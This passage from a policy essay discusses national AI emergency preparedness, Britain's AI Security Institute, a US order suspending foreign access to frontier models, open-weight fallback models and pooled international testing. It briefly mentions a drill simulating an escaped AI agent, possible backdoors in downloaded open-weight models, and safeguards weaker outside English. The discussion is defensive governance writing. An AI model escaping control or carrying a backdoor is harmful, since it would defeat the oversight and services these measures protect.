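Emergency response seems to lag behind other parts of AI governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents, and international exercises.

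The assessment relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would miss a secret emergency plan and might give credit for an untested published one. Its contributors included several AI developers, including Alibaba and Baidu, and its writing group worked mainly at Chinese institutions. The finding is still plausible, because a government can set up an office by announcement, but an incident system needs companies, agencies and other countries to take part.

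China has done more planning on paper than most countries. Its emergency law divides the work into four phases, in which officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs of one, respond when it happens, and rebuild afterwards. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that set four levels of severity and apply the same four phases to generative AI. The committee told providers to monitor their services continuously and prepare before an emergency.

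One advantage of this approach is that China can use an existing emergency system in which officials already know their responsibilities. But Zhang and colleagues consider preparedness for AI catastrophes underdeveloped. Chinese rules on AI have mainly targeted harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific protections if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare these policies to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so their proposal would do more to prevent an emergency than to help officials respond to one.

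In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the US government's work with AI companies, civil society groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps power companies, hospitals and other essential services defend their computers, had no visible role in the project. A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

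CISA joined the NSA and a White House office in the cryptography statement of 2 December, so it had some part in the government's response, but that doesn't mean it helped to plan the warning. CISA's contacts matter most at the fifth step, when someone has to reach thousands of organisations that have never dealt with an AI company or an intelligence agency.

Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber security only after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

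Governments can use exercises to find such gaps before an attacker does, and the exercises take little staff time. If 30 officials and company staff each spent two days on an exercise twice a year, the total would be 120 working days, a little over half of one person's working year. The organisers could send a false report of an escaped agent to the duty officer on a Friday night and time each step of the response. They would learn whether anyone answered, how long it took to reach someone at the developer who could switch off the model, and whether the hospitals received instructions they could use.

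## What countries without leading AI developers gain from their own capacity

Most governments have no frontier developer under their own law, so in an exercise like that, the person who can switch off the model will often be in San Francisco. These governments call the remedy "AI sovereignty". ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief, uses the phrase to mean keeping the ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and is used.

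A country without leading AI developers could use its own capacity to judge foreign systems for itself, keep services running if a foreign supplier or that supplier's government cuts off access, or build models at home. Each aim needs different public capacity, and money spent on one may do little for the others.

| Aim | Public capacity that serves it | What that capacity won't provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
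| Judging foreign systems | Testers, private test questions, and access by law or contract | Continued use of the system |
| Keeping services running | Stored open-weight models, computers to run them, and staff who have practised switching | The abilities of the newest closed models |
| Building models at home | Large computers, training data and researchers | Knowledge of flaws in other developers' safeguards |

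### Judging foreign systems

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (October 2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, used history to argue for public expertise. He recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first.

In this argument, AISI is the modern equivalent of a factory inspectorate, although it has no power to make developers give it access. Its supporters say that it keeps Britain informed and gives it a voice. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. According to CEPA, AISI was the only tester outside the United States to get access to Mythos when Anthropic withheld the model in April. British ministers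 therefore had their own experts' assessment of its hacking abilities, while most other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI published.

The evidence that Britain influences others is more mixed. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could also be an honest broker on technical questions, because AISI doesn't belong to either AI superpower. But AISI needs the developers' consent to see new models, and in September they put the wishes of the White House first, which wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw them, Stan reported. AISI's access was later restored, which may show that Britain has some influence, but the administration didn't immediately explain why it had changed its mind.

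A government has a stronger position as a customer. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) points out that British hospitals, welfare offices and councils use hundreds of AI systems that outsiders can test only if the vendor agrees. The buyer can make that agreement a condition of the sale. A hospital trust could insist on the right to test a triage system on its own past cases and retest it after every update.

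The armed forces have the same problem. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that a state that can't identify a system's failures itself has to rely on the vendor. techUK represents technology companies, some of which would sell the tests, but the point holds whoever runs the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service certify domestic firms that meet them. AISI would need a wider mandate for this, and its roughly 100 technical staff couldn't examine hundreds of systems themselves.

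### When a supplier or its government cuts access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company announced 18 days after the order that the controls had been relaxed, and that it restored Fable 5 worldwide.

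AISI's work did not protect British users from the order. Anthropic listed the institute among the groups that had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The order still covered everyone in Britain without American citizenship, which, as worded, would have included most of AISI's staff.

The damage was probably limited, because Fable had gone on sale only that week and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order covering the older models too would have done much more damage. The order was also a new kind of control, since American export controls had previously focused on chips and tools rather than on access to AI itself, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*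 (2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

George Williamson, head of Britain's national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, has concluded that the country needs its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). That is a good reason for Britain to control a model, but it doesn't have to build one, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months at hacking. Most public services don't need this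 year's best model.

The fallback needs computers, and 64 chips would be enough to run several copies of most large open-weight models. Reserving them for a year would cost $1.1–2.2 million at the rate used earlier of $2 to $4 an hour per chip. Britain has committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, according to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, so it could afford far more. It would still depend on American-designed chips, but less tightly, because the machines already in Bristol would keep working for years if Washington blocked exports.

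Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a downloaded copy could contain a backdoor. Testers who evaluate foreign systems can therefore also help keep services running by examining the fallback model before anyone needs it. Staff also need to practise switching models. A tax office that has written all its instructions for one company's model may get poor answers from another, and it would be better to discover this before an outage.

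### Building models at home

Narayan also said in October that Britain couldn't rely entirely on technology built overseas. A week after his speech, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, warned that the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" and called for a sovereignty plan, according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026). *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) described the remedy as urgent investment in domestic firms.

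The Sovereign AI Fund is meant to help with this. It grew out of a Sovereign AI Unit, for which ministers set aside up to £500 million in 2025 to back British AI companies and resources they could use. An early commitment of up to £8 million went to OpenBind, a project to collect data on how drugs attach to proteins. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the wider plan at £1.1 billion.

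Investments like OpenBind could make Britain richer, and a country with something other countries want is harder to cut off. But they wouldn't replace a frontier model. £500 million (about $670 million) would rent the chips for only two to four of the 10²⁶-operation training runs costed earlier. In an open letter, British technology executives, who have an obvious interest in such spending, asked for £20 billion (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is more than 300 times AISI's planned £60 million a year.

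Even spending £20 billion might not make a country independent in AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) stresses that leading systems need enormous amounts of capital, talent and energy, and depend on global supply chains.

Switzerland shows what a smaller country can get for less money. In September 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and published the weights, training recipe and data documentation. The telecoms company Swisscom offered customers access to the model, hosted in Swiss data centres.

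Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released 14 months earlier. Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, but it was never near the frontier. It is useful as a fallback for translating letters or summarising documents, especially since outsiders can check what went into it. But the Swiss government can't use it to find out whether the next American or Chinese model will help someone build a weapon.

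The European Union has put more of its public money into computing hardware. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. On the assumptions used earlier, it could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 121 days if nobody else used it. Scientists across Europe use JUPITER, so the EU would have to decide that training one model justified suspending their work on it for about four months.

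### Testing together

Countries can share the work of evaluating foreign models more easily than the work of building their own. Ten members, including the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and Britain, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's first joint test, in late 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its use of several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Singapore then led a second exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, in which testers found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Testers in London or Washington might not have checked for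 this weakness, but a government whose citizens mostly speak Telugu or Kiswahili would want to know about it.

Both exercises used models whose weights the members could download, so no member had to ask a developer for early access. Joint tests of closed models have involved fewer countries. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, because both had agreements with the developers.

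Pooling could save a lot of money. The table shows the costs for ten countries that share them equally, based on the earlier estimate of 96 testers for two dozen models a year, at £120,000 per tester including overheads.

| Arrangement | Testers in all ten countries | Annual cost per country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every country tests everything | 960 | £11.5 million |
| One shared team | 96 | £1.2 million |
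| One shared team, and ten testers in each country | 196 | £2.4 million |
| Two separate shared teams, and ten testers in each country | 292 | £3.5 million |

Developers would gain too, by facing one or two sets of tests instead of the patchwork that CEPA fears. But some duplication is useful. If one team misses 30% of serious flaws and a second team independently misses 30%, together they miss only 9%. A second team is therefore worth paying for, and it should build some of its own tools so that a weakness in Inspect doesn't affect both teams' results.

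Secrecy limits what a pool of countries can do. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that Britain's partnership with the US rests on the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kenya, Japan and Singapore aren't members, and the US is unlikely to share its test questions about nuclear weapons with all of them. A ten-country pool would probably run language, fraud and safeguard tests jointly and leave weapons-related tests to smaller groups.

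Members' interests also differ. A country that sees a new hacking model first can repair its own systems first, and its spies may prefer that other countries wait for access. In September the US asked one of its closest allies for this kind of head start.

### Proposals for a shared laboratory

A permanent laboratory would go further than joint exercises. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared planned "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips, to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. CERN is a suitable model for sharing expensive machines but less suitable for dangerous tests, because it publishes its science and has no need to hide it from other countries.

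In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international agency that would grow out of the network of institutes. It would begin with shared evaluations, then develop safeguards, check whether countries followed them, and eventually inspect data centres. Separately, the US and its allies would train frontier models in a joint public-private project. Belfield thought this could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large companies or single states.

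Countries that took part would get access to advanced chips, and a further agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing them. Small states would therefore have a strong reason to join, but they would be in a weak position once they had. The US could use its control over chips to settle disputes inside the project, much as it used its influence over developers in September. If the network's members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the US would also cover nearly half the budget, and its withdrawal could close the laboratory.

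Belfield assumed that progress would keep coming mainly from more computing power, and said the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that. Kaplan's account of recent progress at Anthropic suggests that better algorithms have partly done so. A laboratory that tests models depends less on Belfield's assumption than one that trains them, and a group of countries could start it without the US. That would remove the risk of the US withdrawing, but the group would still need American companies to provide their closed models.

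### What a small state should keep at home

Chemical weapons inspection offers a precedent for dividing testing between national laboratories and a shared international system. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, scientists at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, identified the agent as a Novichok, and the prime minister announced the finding to Parliament on 12 March. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then sent samples to laboratories in other countries, which confirmed the finding a month later. Britain could act quickly because it had its own laboratory, and the outside confirmation made the result harder to dismiss. Most members of the organisation have no laboratory qualified for this work and rely on those that do.

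A small state can do the same with most AI tests, but I think it should keep four things:

- about ten people who can read the pool's raw results, repeat a few tests and advise ministers
- tests in its own languages and on its own public services, with a right of access in every purchase contract
- an official on call who can order a shutdown or warn hospitals, banks and power companies
- a tested open-weight model, with enough computing power under its own control to keep essential services running

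A national team of ten people may be too small to stay good. If three leave in a year, the team has lost almost a third of its knowledge, and the country might learn more by paying a neighbour for help. A sensible compromise is to send each tester to a laboratory shared with other countries for a year or two at a time. The country still needs somebody at home, because an ally's summary may leave out what the ally prefers to keep secret.

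The case for an on-call official is stronger, because no foreign laboratory can give orders to the country's hospitals. An existing cyber security agency could do the job, since it already has the necessary contacts.

The fallback model is easiest to cut when budgets are tight, because it may sit unused for years. Vaccine factories have the same problem, as the argument over Connaught showed, and regular use is a good answer in both cases. The government could run routine translation on the fallback every day and expand it when a supplier disappears. The computers can also be abroad. Estonia has kept backup copies of important state data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. This costs less than a second national data centre, and the copies would survive an attack on Estonia, but the arrangement works only as long as Luxembourg honours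 the agreement.
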